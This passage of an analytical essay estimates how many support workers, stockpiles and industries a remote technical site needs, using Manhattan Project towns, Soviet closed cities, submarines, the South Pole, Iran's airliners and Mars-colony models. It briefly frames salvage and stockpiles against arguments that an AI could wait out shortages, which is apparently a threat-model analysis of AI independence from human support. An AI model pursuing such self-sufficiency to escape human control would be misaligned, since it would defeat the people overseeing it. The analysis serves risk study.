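| Soldiers in the fire department, December | 90 |
| Soldiers in the security office, December | 84 |
| Soldiers working full time in the shops, December | 43 |
| Total | about 2,900 |

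With 10,000 residents, a is about 0.29, assuming Zia's staff stayed at 1,800 through December. Adding the 167 civilians who worked in the shops would raise a to about 0.31. The 0.29 figure includes people who lived elsewhere, since about 518 passengers a day rode the buses in December. Some Zia workers also probably maintained laboratory buildings.

With guards included, the population multiplier was 4.8 if p was 0.5 and 3.3 if p was still 0.6. At a p of 0.5, excluding the military police and the soldiers in the security office lowers a to about 0.24 and the multiplier to 3.8. In a town built for 3,000 technicians, security on this scale would therefore add about 3,000 residents.

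The other two towns relied on contractors from the start. Groves decided that running Oak Ridge would take too much of his deputy's time and asked the Turner Construction Company to do it. Turner set up the Roane-Anderson Company, which ran the laundries, cafeterias, buses, water, heating, schools, police and housing. In Richland, DuPont collected the garbage and ran the police and fire services. A history of the plant there by the Manhattan District (1946), the Army organization in charge of the project, also lists a hospital, a children's nursery and mosquito control among the town's services.

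### Keeping workers from quitting

Thousands of Hanford's early construction workers left because they disliked living in tents and barracks with almost nothing to do. Recruiters interviewed more than 225,000 people to fill 45,000 to 53,000 jobs, according to the museum's page on the camp. That is at least four people per job, but some of them never started work, so the ratio isn't comparable with turnover rates at fly-in mines.

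A Manhattan District personnel history attributes turnover partly to wartime competition from employers who paid well, and partly to the project's isolation, secrecy, poor transport and lack of housing. To reduce turnover, managers improved housing and recreation, asked local shops to open at hours that suited the workers, and interviewed people who were leaving to try to persuade them to stay. A worker who quit while still needed got no "certificate of availability" from the employer, which in theory kept him out of other jobs for sixty days.

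At Hanford, DuPont and the Army added recreation, higher pay and better services in the second half of 1943, and turnover dropped substantially. They made these changes at about the same time, so it is unclear which one mattered most. *Distillations*, a history of science magazine, describes nativity scenes, a Santa Claus with a sleigh, and pay wagons that took wages to men in the field. It also reports that families lived in Richland, while single workers lived in barracks segregated by race and sex.

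Los Alamos had two theaters, a bowling alley, tennis courts and several dozen clubs. In August 1944 its commander recorded that the food store had to stock more kinds of goods than Army regulations allowed, because otherwise the scientists and their families would not do their best work. The bowling alley, like the swimming pool at Churchill Falls, may have been part of the cost of keeping skilled people.

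Hiring spouses reduced the number of outsiders that managers had to recruit and house. Petcher and his wife both worked in the Hanford mess hall, and many of the Los Alamos teachers were married to project employees. About 60 young Native American women came in by bus each day to work as maids, partly so that wives could take jobs. In the formula, hiring a spouse raises p without adding a resident. If a is 0.3, raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the multiplier from 5 to 3.3, so a town with 3,000 technicians needs 10,000 people instead of 15,000. Nursery staff and maids offset part of this reduction because they raise a.

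Managers offered family housing only to some workers. At Los Alamos, civilian laboratory staff could have family homes but soldiers could not, which was one source of lasting hostility between them. The rules were much harsher for Black workers at one Oak Ridge construction camp. Husbands and wives could not live together, a barbed wire fence surrounded the women's huts, and parents could not bring their children to Oak Ridge until after the war, according to the K-25 History Center's *Life in Happy Valley*. Rules like these made the towns' populations look small relative to their workforces, because some workers' children lived elsewhere.

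### Soviet closed cities

The Soviet Union built Arzamas-16, now called Sarov, as its first nuclear weapons laboratory in 1946. A year later it founded the plutonium city of Chelyabinsk-40, later Chelyabinsk-65 and now Ozersk. Gulag prisoners and army construction troops did much of the early building. They lived in camps, so counts of the towns' permanent residents in those years omit many of the people on site, just as counts of Richland omit the Hanford camp. The prisoners' guards were also support workers.

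Barbed wire and guards surrounded the cities, and nobody could enter or leave without permission. In return, residents had better food, housing, goods and health care than other Soviet citizens, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The state brought the food in from outside, so the people who grew it worked elsewhere. Good shops helped keep skilled workers in place, as they did at Los Alamos.

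Sokova's *Russia's Ten Nuclear Cities* lists the main plant in each city. Sarov has the VNIIEF laboratory and the Avangard weapons plant, and Ozersk has Mayak, the plutonium complex. The census counted 87,652 people in Sarov in 2002 and 92,047 in 2010, about nine times the population of Los Alamos in 1946. Ozersk had about 82,000 people in 2010.

Employment at the plants is less certain, and the ranges here are rough estimates. If Sarov's two plants together had 15,000 to 25,000 staff, the city had 3.7 to 6.1 residents per plant employee. If Mayak had 12,000 to 16,000 staff, Ozersk had 5.1 to 6.8.

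The ratios are probably higher than in the wartime American towns because many residents have stayed for life. Under the earlier assumptions about working ages and life spans, a fifth of a stable population is over 60, which would be about 18,000 people in Sarov. Los Alamos in 1945 had almost no pensioners. The Russian cities have also gained employers unrelated to the plants over time, whose staff count as residents even when they do no support work.

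### Residents per core worker

The next table gives the figures for each town. Who counts as a core worker differs from row to row because the sources cover different groups.

| Town and date | Residents | Workers counted as core | Residents per core worker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oak Ridge, mid-1945 | 75,000 | 82,000, every job on the site | 0.9 |
| Oak Ridge, end of 1946 | 42,000 | 28,000, every job on the site | 1.5 |
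| Richland, spring 1945 | 15,401 | about 5,300, all resident employees | 2.9 |
| Los Alamos, late 1945 | 8,200 | 2,300 to 3,300 laboratory staff | 2.5 to 3.6 |
| Los Alamos, end of 1946 | 10,000 | 2,100 to 3,100 laboratory staff | 3.3 to 4.8 |
| Sarov, 2010 | 92,000 | 15,000 to 25,000 plant staff | 3.7 to 6.1 |
| Ozersk, 2010 | 82,000 | 12,000 to 16,000 plant staff | 5.1 to 6.8 |

The figures in the Oak Ridge rows are too low to use as population multipliers, because they count cooks and police as core workers. If three-quarters of the jobs at the end of 1946 were in the plants, the multiplier would be 2.0, which would still be too low because of commuters.

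The estimate for Richland is based on its planned housing. DuPont and the Army planned 2,500 conventional houses, 1,800 prefabricated houses and 25 dormitories. At one employee per house and 40 per dormitory, that is 5,300 employees. Some of them ran the town, and if they made up a quarter of the total, the multiplier was about 3.9.

For Los Alamos in late 1945, the core includes the Special Engineer Detachment, a unit of technically trained soldiers that reached 1,823 men that October. The rest of the range comes from assuming that the University of California, which ran the laboratory, employed another 500 to 1,500 civilian scientists and technicians. Adding the civil servants, guards and Army engineers who ran the town gives a *p* of about 0.7, which fits a population with children but no old people. The 1946 row uses the staff-list estimate of *a* and a *p* between 0.5 and 0.6.

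The towns with identifiable core staff had 2.5 to 6.8 residents per core staff member, so 3,000 technicians would need 7,500 to about 20,000 residents. The upper half of that range is more relevant to a site that has to last for decades, because the low figures come from young towns that relied on soldiers without families. Even the Russian figures may understate the number of residents needed per technician, since plant staff include clerks, guards and canteen workers.

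### Supplies from the national economy

These multipliers leave out the people who made what the towns used. Trucks brought supplies to Los Alamos from a railhead in Santa Fe, a 92-mile round trip, or from Albuquerque, a 228-mile round trip. By the end of 1946 the town had 1,180 vehicles, many of them worn-out vehicles from Oak Ridge and Hanford, and its mechanics bought spare parts on the open market. Factories in distant cities made most of Oak Ridge's second batch of houses in sections. At Richland the government bought out and evicted a farming community of about 600 people, so the town lost its nearest food producers.

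Oak Ridge also depended on outside power. Groves called it the second-largest customer of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility in the region. The site almost certainly used less than the seventh of national power production that Atomic Archive reports, because the TVA's entire output was well under a tenth of the national total. Even a much smaller share would have required many dam operators, line workers and coal miners outside the site.

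More than 600,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at some point, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, but far fewer worked on it at once. The peak figures for Oak Ridge employment, the Hanford camp and Los Alamos fell on different dates and add up to only about 140,000. The project also had smaller sites elsewhere, but much of the difference probably comes from turnover. The 600,000 excludes the workers' families, the farmers who fed them and most of the people who made their steel, trucks and clothing.

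## Using up stocks instead of employing support workers

The trucks that supplied Los Alamos carried goods that people elsewhere had made fairly recently. A site can also live for a while on goods that people made years ago, which is *drawdown*. Until its stocks of wheat, diesel, antibiotics and bearings run out or spoil, the site can manage without the people who would otherwise be producing them.

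Using up stocks lowers a, the number of support workers per resident. If half of all residents work and stored goods cut a from 0.4 to 0.3, then 3,000 technicians need a total population of 15,000 instead of 30,000 for as long as the goods last. How much labor a stock replaces depends on how people would otherwise produce the goods. Growing a year's wheat for 10,000 people takes about five farm workers with machines and about 900 by hand without fertilizer, so a full silo replaces far more workers in a town that has no combine harvesters.

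### How long a stock lasts

The endurance of a stock, T, is the usable amount, S, divided by the rate of use, u:

T = S/u.

If the site produces some of the item at a rate m, the stock shrinks at the rate u − m and lasts T = S/(u − m). A town of 10,000 eating only wheat needs about 2,770 tonnes a year, so 8,300 tonnes would last three years. If its own farms grew 80 percent of the wheat, the same stock would last 15 years, provided it kept that long.

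A site can run on its stocks only until the first essential item runs out. The next table gives invented stocks for the town of 10,000. It assumes 40 residents who each use 15 vials of insulin a year, 60 trucks that each have ten tires that last two years, and 500 electronic control boards, 4 percent of which fail each year.

| Item | Usable stock | Use per year | Stock divided by use | Rough storage life |
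| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter cartridges for the water plant | 360 | 480 | 9 months | Many years |
| Grain | 8,300 tonnes | 2,770 tonnes | 3 years | 10 years or more if dry |
| Insulin | 2,400 vials | 600 vials | 4 years | 2 to 3 years |
| Truck tires | 1,200 | 300 | 4 years | 6 to 10 years |
| Control boards | 120 | 20 | 6 years | 10 years or more |

The filters fail first, leaving the town without safe drinking water after nine months, when it still has more than two years of grain. Doubling the grain store would not have helped, but 1,600 more cartridges would have made the filters last four years. Insulin would then run out first, after two to three years, followed by the grain. Insulin sets the limit for the site if the aim is to keep all the residents alive, since the 40 with diabetes would die without it, but not if the aim is only to keep the turbines running.

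Rationing makes stocks of filters, grain and fuel last longer. At 2,000 kcal a day instead of 2,500, the grain lasts about three years and nine months. Rationing can't extend the shelf life of goods that spoil, such as insulin, vaccines and many other drugs. Once there is enough of these to last until they expire, any more would be wasted.

Engineers can estimate how fast a large group of machines will wear out, but not when a single machine will fail. At 20 failures a year, random variation mostly averages out, so the 120 spare boards will probably last close to six years. Small stocks are riskier. Suppose a site has ten pumps of one model and two spares, and each pump has a 5 percent chance of failing in a given year. One pump fails every two years on average, so the site can expect the third failure, which it has no spare for, after six years. But there is a 19 percent chance that it happens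 within three years. If the site depends on ten models of pump, with ten pumps and two spares of each, the chance that at least one model has a failure with no spare left within three years is about 88 percent. A site with thousands of kinds of part will almost certainly run out of some of them early, even if the average stock is generous.

### Submarine patrols

A nuclear submarine's stock of food runs out long before its reactor fuel. The reactor of a British Astute-class submarine can run for up to 25 years, according to SlashGear's *How Long Can A Military Submarine Stay Underwater?*. The crew makes oxygen and fresh water from seawater, so neither runs out while the machinery works. NAVSUP, the US Navy's supply command, says the length of a submerged patrol depends mainly on how much food the ship can carry. UK Defence Journal describes 90 days of food as typical, which is about a hundredth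 of the reactor's life.

The food does not weigh much. When the American submarine Triton went around the world underwater in 1960, it carried 38 tons of provisions for 225 people over 85 days, or about 4 pounds per person per day. At that rate, a crew of 135 needs about 24 tons for 90 days. Space limits how much food a submarine can carry, and the chef Heston Blumenthal has demonstrated to the Royal Navy that more compact food could double a 90-day stock to 180 days.

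Some submarine patrols have lasted well over 90 days. The U.S. Department of War gives the record for a ballistic missile submarine as 140 days, by USS Pennsylvania. That is presumably an American record, since the British missile submarine HMS Vengeance reportedly spent 201 days underwater on a patrol that made news in March 2024. Long patrols can be hard on the crew. The National Interest's *The 4 Letter Word That Is Every Nuclear Submarine's 'Achilles Heel'* describes a patrol by a submarine of the same class as Vengeance on which food ran short, sailors shared rations and medics handed out caffeine tablets for fatigue.

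The submarine's crew puts off repairs as well as food deliveries. American missile submarines average 77 days on patrol, followed by about five weeks of work in port, according to SlashGear's *How Long Can A Military Submarine Stay At Sea*. They therefore spend almost half a day in port for each day at sea. Each of these submarines has two crews, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that the incoming crew spends a few weeks repairing and restocking before it sails. A headcount taken at sea would miss the second crew, the shipyard workers and the people who loaded the food.

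### The South Pole winter

The South Pole station goes about eight and a half months each year without deliveries. In 2013 no LC-130 cargo plane landed between mid-February and 1 November, according to The Antarctic Sun's *Winter isolation finally comes to an end at South Pole* (2013), although two smaller planes stopped to refuel on 5 October. The 40 or 50 people who stay for the winter get no new medical supplies in that time, according to *What's a winterover?* by WIPAC, the physics center that helps run the IceCube neutrino detector at the Pole. Much of their food and fuel is stored in a large unheated steel arch under the ice (IceCube, *Week 27 at the Pole*).

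Fuel makes up most of the weight. Fifty people need about 26 tons of food for the winter at the submarine rate of 4 pounds per person per day, or about two LC-130 loads. They need about 155,000 gallons of fuel at the station's average of 12 gallons per person per day, or about 40 loads. Actual winter fuel use is probably higher, because a nearly empty station still needs heat and the telescopes still need power. A site with a nuclear reactor or a hydroelectric dam could get through the same winter with a small fraction of the tonnage.

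brr.fyi's *Last Flight Out*, a blog post by someone who wintered there, describes the preceding summer as a time of stockpiling food and fuel, finishing projects, updating infrastructure and training people. A tractor convoy delivered the last fuel and supplies a few days before the station closed on 15 February. The estimate of 4 to 5.5 support workers per researcher in winter leaves out these summer workers, as well as the tractor drivers and aircrews, although the winter crew lives on what they did.

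Stocks could not replace every kind of support. In June 2016 a rescue mission set out for the South Pole in the dark to collect a sick worker (Long 2016, *Wind, Cold, and Altitude Sickness*, National Geographic). The station is also a weak test of longer isolation, because its planners know roughly when the planes will return and the crew can leave many repairs until then.

### Salvage

When the number of people whom a set of machines serves falls sharply, the machines left per person increase, and mechanics can take parts from the idle ones. This is salvage, and arguments that an AI could wait out shortages lean on it. The supply depends on how far the population has fallen. Let k be the old population divided by the new one, s the share of idle machines whose part still works, and λ the share of working machines that need that part each year. If people need the same number of machines per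 head as before, each working machine has k − 1 idle ones behind it, and the salvaged parts last

T = s(k − 1)/λ.

Suppose a population with 1,000 trucks falls from 100,000 to 10,000, and the survivors need only 100 of the trucks. If a fifth of the trucks in use need a new fuel pump each year, and half of the pumps in the 900 idle trucks still work, the salvaged pumps will last 22.5 years. If the population had only halved, there would be one idle truck for each one in use, and the pumps would last 2.5 years. If it had not fallen, k would be 1 and there would be no idle trucks to strip for parts. A remote site that loses its suppliers but keeps all its residents also has no idle machines to strip, unless it can reach abandoned ones elsewhere.

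Rubber seals, batteries and some electronic components also age in idle machines. If the number of usable pumps in the idle trucks halved every ten years through aging alone, the supply would last about 13.5 years instead of 22.5. Parts also have to match, so 900 idle trucks of a dozen models may include only a few with parts that fit the trucks in use. Finally, mechanics have to find a part, get to it, remove it, test it and carry it back.

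James Beldon, a former Royal Air Force officer, estimates in The National's *Latest US and European sanctions pile pressure on Iran's aviation sector* (2024) that using a part from another aircraft takes at least twice the work of installing a new one. Mechanics can damage the part as they remove it, and a part that worked in one aircraft may not work in the next. If a site has 25 full-time mechanics fitting new parts and switches entirely to salvaged ones, it needs at least 25 more. At five residents per technician, those 25 add 125 people to the town. The factory workers who used to make the parts lived outside the boundary, so salvage moves some of their work inside it.

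### Iran's airliners

Iran's airlines have relied on salvage for years because US sanctions restrict their access to new aircraft and spare parts. In 2021 the deputy head of the country's airline association said that more than 170 aircraft, over half of the fleet, were grounded for lack of parts, especially engines (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Half of Iran's Civil Jets Grounded For Lack of Spare Parts*). Later counts are similar. In December 2025 Iran International, a broadcaster critical of the Iranian government, cited a report that put the grounded share at about 60 percent and the fleet's average age at around 28 years. The association's secretary said that about 150 of 250 to 300 passenger aircraft were flying before the war with the United States and Israel began in February 2026 (Baghishov 2026, *Most of Iran’s airports remain fully operational*).

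If those counts are roughly comparable, the airlines kept about 40 to 60 percent of the fleet flying for more than four years, with 0.7 to 1.5 grounded aircraft for each one flying. Salvage alone wouldn't explain a result this good, because engines were the part most often missing, and an aircraft grounded for lack of a working engine can't supply one.

Repairs made up some of the difference. In December 2025 IranAir, the national carrier, returned three grounded aircraft to service, according to EghtesadOnline (2025). An Airbus A310 needed engine repairs, a major scheduled inspection and a search for hidden cracks, and a Fokker 100 needed a replacement engine and overhauled landing gear.

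Smuggling made up more of the shortfall. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Grounds Iranian Airlines with Sweeping Sanctions Action*, from September 2026, alleges that at least three Boeing 777s from retired fleets reached Mahan Air, a private Iranian airline, through the United Arab Emirates and Oman that summer. It also accuses a Malaysian company of coordinating shipments of American-made parts. The United States is not a neutral source on Iran, but retired foreign aircraft would explain how the fleet held up. In terms of the formula, Iran had an inflow as well as a stock, so its experience is a poor guide to how long an airline could fly with no outside parts.

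The war removed some of the donor aircraft. Travel Extra's *Iran lost 100 civilian aircraft during 40-day war* (2026) reports the transport minister's statement that only eight of about 100 lost aircraft had been flying and that airlines were using the other 92 for engines and parts. Subtracting these losses from the association secretary's count reduces the number of grounded aircraft per working one to 0.4 or less. The loss figures are doubtful, though. Ajel News' *Iranian transport minister says war damaged 100 planes, 140 ships* (2026) reports the same statement as about 100 aircraft damaged and eight destroyed. According to ABC Color's *La aviación comerical iraní sufre una grave escasez de aviones* (2026), IranAir's chief said in October that about 80 of some 140 working aircraft had been hit and about 40 destroyed. Yeni Şafak's *Iran says 20-30 planes destroyed during war with US,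 Israel* gives his figure as 20 to 30 destroyed.

Old aircraft also become less safe as parts run short. *Sicherheitsbedenken* (2026), an article on a German aviation news site, reports that Iran withdrew 41 McDonnell Douglas airliners in October 2026 because of possible engine faults. If all 41 had been flying, they would have been almost a third of the 130 aircraft the airline association counted in April. A member of parliament accused the airlines of using the high price of spare parts as an excuse.

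Older aircraft are easier to improvise repairs for than modern ones, which need regular software updates and advanced chips, according to the analyst Richard Aboulafia. After Western countries cut Russia off from aircraft parts, he told DW's *Sanctions* that stripping Russian jets for parts would therefore work for only six to twelve months. That was too pessimistic, as Russian airlines were still flying Western jets years later, again with help from parts bought through other countries. But his reason still applies to a modern data center, whose equipment is more like a new jet than a 28-year-old one.

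### What can wait, and for how long

The table sorts support work by how long a well-stocked site could go without it. The periods are rough and assume the site prepared in advance.

| Time without the work | Support work | What the site relies on meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours to days | Water treatment, emergency care, firefighting | Storage tanks, first aid |
| Weeks | Fresh food deliveries, most cleaning, routine dentistry | Pantries, tolerance of discomfort |
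| Three months to a year | Deliveries of all food and fuel, major overhauls | Stores like those of a submarine or the South Pole station |
| Two to ten years | Grain farming; making tires, filters and many drugs | Silos, sealed stocks, salvage |
| Decades | Building dams, roads and housing; making steel and heavy machinery | Structures and machines that already exist |

The work in the first row needs people on site every day, and no stock can replace them. The work in the last two rows employs most of the off-site workers counted under a wide boundary, so drawdown removes the largest part of the support labor for the longest time. A site could look nearly self-sufficient for a decade while its stocks and buildings ran down.

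Postponed maintenance usually takes more work later. Suppose a site needs 100 workers for upkeep but stops doing it, and the existing backlog grows by 10 percent a year because leaks rot floors and worn bearings ruin shafts. After five years the site has skipped 500 worker-years of upkeep and needs about 610 to clear the backlog. After twenty years it has skipped 2,000 and needs about 5,700. The 10 percent is invented, and some equipment deteriorates more slowly, but the pattern is familiar in Antarctica. According to the U.S. Antarctic Program Blue Ribbon Panel, a review in 1996–97 found that the aging South Pole station had become a safety hazard and recommended replacing it. McMurdo's failing warehouse floor is a smaller example.

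Refilling a stock also adds to the work. A town that has eaten its three-year grain reserve must grow twice its usual harvest for the next three years to rebuild it. That takes about five more farm workers with machines, or about 900 more by hand. Growing what the town eats by hand already takes 900 workers, so more than a third of a workforce of 5,000 would be growing grain. Trucks and pumps that the town bought together would also tend to wear out and need replacing within the same few years.

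## How many people an industrial economy needs

When a site's stocks run out and nobody outside will sell it new trucks and pumps, its residents have to make their own. Support labor then includes the people who cast the pump housings, draw the wire, refine the lubricating oil and build the machines for these jobs. Planners of Mars settlements have studied this problem most directly, since a settlement there could easily lose its suppliers. Published estimates run from 22 people to hundreds of millions.

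Much of the spread in these estimates comes from authors answering different questions. Genetic survival requires enough people to keep having healthy children for many generations. Survival with simple technology requires enough labor to feed, house and clothe everyone, however crudely. Industrial self-sufficiency requires enough people to make everything the population uses, including its machines. A group that must keep a power station or data center running indefinitely needs at least the industries that supply that equipment, so its requirements are close to those of industrial self-sufficiency.

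Genetics is unlikely to be the obstacle. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (Salotti, 2020) reports that Marin and Beluffi simulated crews on a space voyage lasting many generations and found that a crew of more than 98 could reasonably survive. Three thousand technicians is well above that number.

### Salotti's model of working time

Jean-Marc Salotti, a researcher at the University of Bordeaux, compares the hours of work that survival takes with the hours that settlers can work. He set out the simplest version in a conference paper, *Minimum number of settlers for survival on another planet* (2019). Settlers can survive if

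r/s(n) < w.

Here r is the hours a year a settler living alone would need to make everything, w is the hours a year a settler can work, and n is the number of settlers. Each settler's workload is divided by the sharing factor, s(n), because settlers specialize and share things such as an oxygen plant. Salotti assumes that s(n) = n^α, with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0, total work grows in proportion to the population, like the support labor in a. If α is 1, total work is the same for any population, like the fixed minimum staff in F.

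Solving for n gives

n > (r/w)^(1/α).

Salotti uses 4,000 hours for w, and one of his values for r is 200,000. With these values, a lone settler would have to do the work of 50 people. The next table keeps both values and changes only α.

| Sharing exponent (α) | Minimum number of settlers |
| --- | --- |
| 0.7 | about 270 |
| 0.6 | about 680 |
| 0.5 | 2,500 |
| 0.4 | about 17,700 |
| 0.3 | about 460,000 |

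Nobody has measured α for a settlement, and halving it from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the minimum almost 700-fold. Salotti used 0.5 and 0.55 and reported a range of 100 to 10,000 settlers, although his formula gives about 350 with his most optimistic inputs.

The 2020 paper divides the work into 31 activities and estimates the hours and the exponent for each. Survival requires that

Σ r_i/n^(α_i) < 0.3125 × 16,487 = 5,152 hours,

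where 16,487 is the number of hours in a Martian year and 0.3125 is the share of it that the average settler can work, after allowing for children and old people. Salotti sets each exponent by estimating how much 100 people would save. He thinks that sharing an oxygen plant would cut the work per person by a factor of 25, which gives an α of 0.7. Farming gets 0.3, because each new settler has to eat, and health care gets 0.1.

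The paper reports a minimum of 110 settlers. Adding up its published hours gives these totals per settler.

| Activities | Hours per Martian year, living alone | Hours per Martian year, with 110 settlers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air, water, food and waste | 6,770 | 774 |
| Energy | 6,960 | 415 |
| Mining, metals, chemicals, glass and clothes | 30,122 | 1,795 |
| Buildings | 6,020 | 605 |
| Children, health care, meals and social life | 8,820 | 3,193 |
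| Total | 58,692 | 6,781 |

The total for 110 settlers is well above the 5,152 hours available, and the inequality doesn't hold until the population reaches about 250. The 5,152 figure also appears to be a mistake. Salotti allots 10 hours in 24 to sleeping, eating and washing, then takes three-quarters of those 10 hours, when he presumably meant three-quarters of the other 14. Correcting this would give about 7,200 hours and lower the minimum population to about 93. With either figure, lowering the exponent for the industrial activities from 0.6 to 0.45, which is within Salotti's stated margins, roughly doubles the minimum.

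A more serious problem is that the model includes the hours of work but not who can do it. With 110 settlers, the industrial hours come to about 50 full-time jobs at 2,000 hours per Earth year. About ten people would run the entire chemical industry, three would make the solar cells, and another three would make all the clothes, including the space suits. Salotti assumes that they could do this without computers or robots, though he concedes that solar cells and space suits would be difficult. He also calls 110 a rough estimate. He chose the model's inputs by judgment, and the model describes a group living under one dome with simple tools.

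### A simulated outpost with deliveries

Arguello, Hammer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling*, report that a stable Mars colony needs at least 22 initial settlers. They simulated settlers with different skills and personalities over 28 years and varied the starting population. They considered a colony stable if it kept at least ten people, or recovered within a year and a half of falling below ten. Ten was their estimate of the staff needed for four essential tasks and emergencies.

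A ship from Earth was due every 78 weeks with food for everyone, and sometimes with four new settlers. The colony also started with about three years of supplies. The researchers were mainly interested in personality and stress, so they left out local industry. Their colony therefore depended on deliveries, as the South Pole station does, and the figure of 22 is weak evidence of how many people could live without them.

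The figure is unreliable even as an estimate for an outpost. Starting populations of 22, 30 and 34 passed the test, but 26 and 38 failed. A larger crew should not inherently do worse, so chance probably decided several of these results. Arguello and colleagues ran the model only five times.

### Estimates for full industrial self-sufficiency

Elon Musk's figure for a self-sustaining Mars colony is a million people, as Brain reports in *Imagining Elon Musk’s Million-Person Mars Colony*. That figure is a target, not the result of a model. Kevin Cannon and Daniel Britt of the University of Central Florida later modeled how a colony could grow to that size within a century, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Million People on Mars May Not Be Wishful Thinking*. But they took the million from Musk's plan, and their study concerned self-sufficiency in food, according to SciTechDaily's *Could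 We Feed One Million People Living on Mars?* (2019), so it doesn't show whether a million people could also make their own tractors.

In the book *How To Industrialize Mars* (Handmer 2018), Casey Handmer, a physicist who has worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, considers which of the 30 most populous countries could make all advanced technology, including aircraft, computer parts, large ships and rockets. He finds six, and doubts whether Russia still belongs among them. The smallest, South Korea, has 51 million people, but he counts it as part of a larger East Asian bloc. In a 2018 talk of the same name, he concluded that a complete set of industries needs a population in the hundreds of millions.

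The comparison could overstate or understate the number of people needed. It could overstate it because a country that can buy phones cheaply has little reason to make them, so the lack of a phone industry doesn't prove that the country couldn't build one. Handmer answers that Iran, North Korea and Cuba had every reason to try and still fell short, though all three were also poorer than South Korea, and Cuba had lost half of its farm fuel. His list also includes weapons that an isolated site could do without. The comparison could understate the number because his six countries trade heavily. The study of American self-sufficiency discussed earlier found that even the United States uses more labor than its own workforce supplies.

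Handmer nevertheless uses a figure of one million for Mars, which he says involves "some hand waving." The figure assumes technology will cut the necessary population from 100 million to one million within about four decades. In a later article, Handmer (2025) says a million settlers would need a hundred times the productivity of today's industrial nations. He also warns of a period when a settlement has too many people to evacuate and too few to be self-sufficient, and puts the critical stage of its growth between about 1,000 and 100,000 people. A town built around 3,000 technicians would fall inside that range.

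In a 2010 essay, the science fiction writer Charles Stross estimated that maintaining current technology takes a minimum of between 100 million and one billion people. Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) quotes the essay. He guessed that civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists. A niche with only 500 experts would have to train 20 new ones a year (which implies 25-year careers), plus their future teachers and replacements for those who drop out. The upper bound is roughly the population of the rich industrial regions, including China's industrial zones.

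In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, the economist John Quiggin (2025) reaches a figure inside Stross's range by a different method. He starts with a generous estimate of 400 million for the American population, then adds 100 million people abroad who make what Americans import and another 100 million who supply those workers, for a total of 600 million. He estimates how many people would be enough, so the minimum could be much lower.

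| Source | People | Target | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arguello and colleagues | 22 | Outpost with deliveries | Simulation |
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | Genetic survival | Simulation |
| Salotti | 110 | Survival with simple technology | Model with estimated inputs |
| Musk | 1 million | Self-sustaining colony | Stated goal |
| Handmer | Hundreds of millions now, perhaps 1 million later | Industrial self-sufficiency | Guess based on existing countries |
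| Stross | 100 million to 1 billion | Current technology | Informed guess |
| Quiggin | 600 million | Current technology | Rough calculation from trade |

### Why the number is large

Adam Smith argued in 1776 that the size of the market limits the division of labor. In his example, ten workers who split up the steps of making pins could produce 48,000 a day. That is more than three pins a day for every resident of a town of 15,000, so a town that size could keep a part-time pin maker busy, but not ten specialists.

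Factories have the same problem. Economists call the output above which a plant's unit costs stop falling much its *minimum efficient scale*. Handmer's example is Australia's main steelworks, which makes about three million tonnes a year. (He gives its workforce as 16,000, which is probably the whole company's.) At the world average of about 220 kg of steel per person per year, a town of 15,000 would use about 3,300 tonnes, which the steelworks makes in about ten hours.

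The town could build a smaller plant, but it would cost more for its size. Chemical engineers use a rule of thumb that a plant's cost rises with its capacity to the power 0.6, so a plant with a thousandth of the capacity would cost about a sixty-third as much, which is 16 times as much per tonne of output. The rule stops holding for very small plants. It also applies to one plant at a time, and the town would need small plants for cement, glass, fertilizer, copper wire and ball bearings as well.

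The total also rises with the number of different products and trades. The US government's 2018 occupational classification has 867 detailed occupations, and even these are broad, because a chemical engineer who makes fertilizer can't simply take over a drug plant. Handmer reports that Iceland's statistics office sorts traded goods into 4,468 categories. Many of these are dispensable, since nine are for cranberry juice, but others cover thousands of separate parts.

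A simple formula shows why the estimates differ so much. If an economy needs K specialties with at least m people in each, and a share p of residents work, then

N = Km/p.

This is the fixed minimum staff again, added up over every trade. The next table uses invented values, except for the 867 occupations and Stross's niche of 500 people, and sets p to 0.5.

| Specialties (K) | People in each (m) | Workers | Residents |
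| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 867 | 10 | 8,670 | about 17,000 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 500,000 | 1 million |
| 100,000 | 500 | 50 million | 100 million |

The last two rows match Musk's figure and the bottom of Stross's range. Choosing between them requires knowing how finely an economy has to divide its work and how few people can keep a specialty going. None of these authors measured either. Very small specialties can also lose their skills, a risk Farrell (2010) raised in *The Tasmania Effect*, a response to Stross.

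### Iceland's imports

Small rich countries avoid the problem by trading. Iceland's imports of goods and services are worth roughly 40 to 45 percent of its GDP, about three times the American share. In Slovenia and Estonia, which have about 2.1 million and 1.4 million people, imports are worth more than two-thirds of GDP. These shares overstate what residents use because they include materials that a country processes and then exports. Iceland's largest group of imports in 2015 went to its aluminum smelters, which export nearly everything they make.

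Spending is a poor measure of dependence. A power station may be unable to run without a control board that costs a few hundred dollars. In a thought experiment, Handmer expects that if trade stopped, Iceland would use up its petroleum first, then lose parts of its electricity supply as components failed, and that living standards would fall to eighteenth- or nineteenth-century levels. Iceland has no commercial ore deposits or onshore oil, but its population of about 335,000 at the time was more than 20 times that of a town of 15,000.

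Handmer also asks whether one large container ship, loaded with 200,000 tonnes of any cargo, could prevent the decline indefinitely. He thinks the problem is very hard, though easier than the same task on Mars. The ship would have to carry a complete set of industries that a third of a million people could run, and no such set exists.

### Simpler designs, machine tools, printing and automation

A population can reduce K by making simpler things. Salotti's settlers grow plants in sunlight, so they need no LED factory, and filter water through natural materials. Britain provides historical evidence that this works for older technology. It was building steam engines in 1801 with about 10.5 million people, although it imported cotton, timber and Swedish iron. Simpler tools usually take more labor, as Cuban farmers found when they replaced tractors with oxen. They also can't do every job. Engineers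 built hydroelectric turbines in the 1890s without electronics, but no nineteenth-century technology can replace the chips in a data center.

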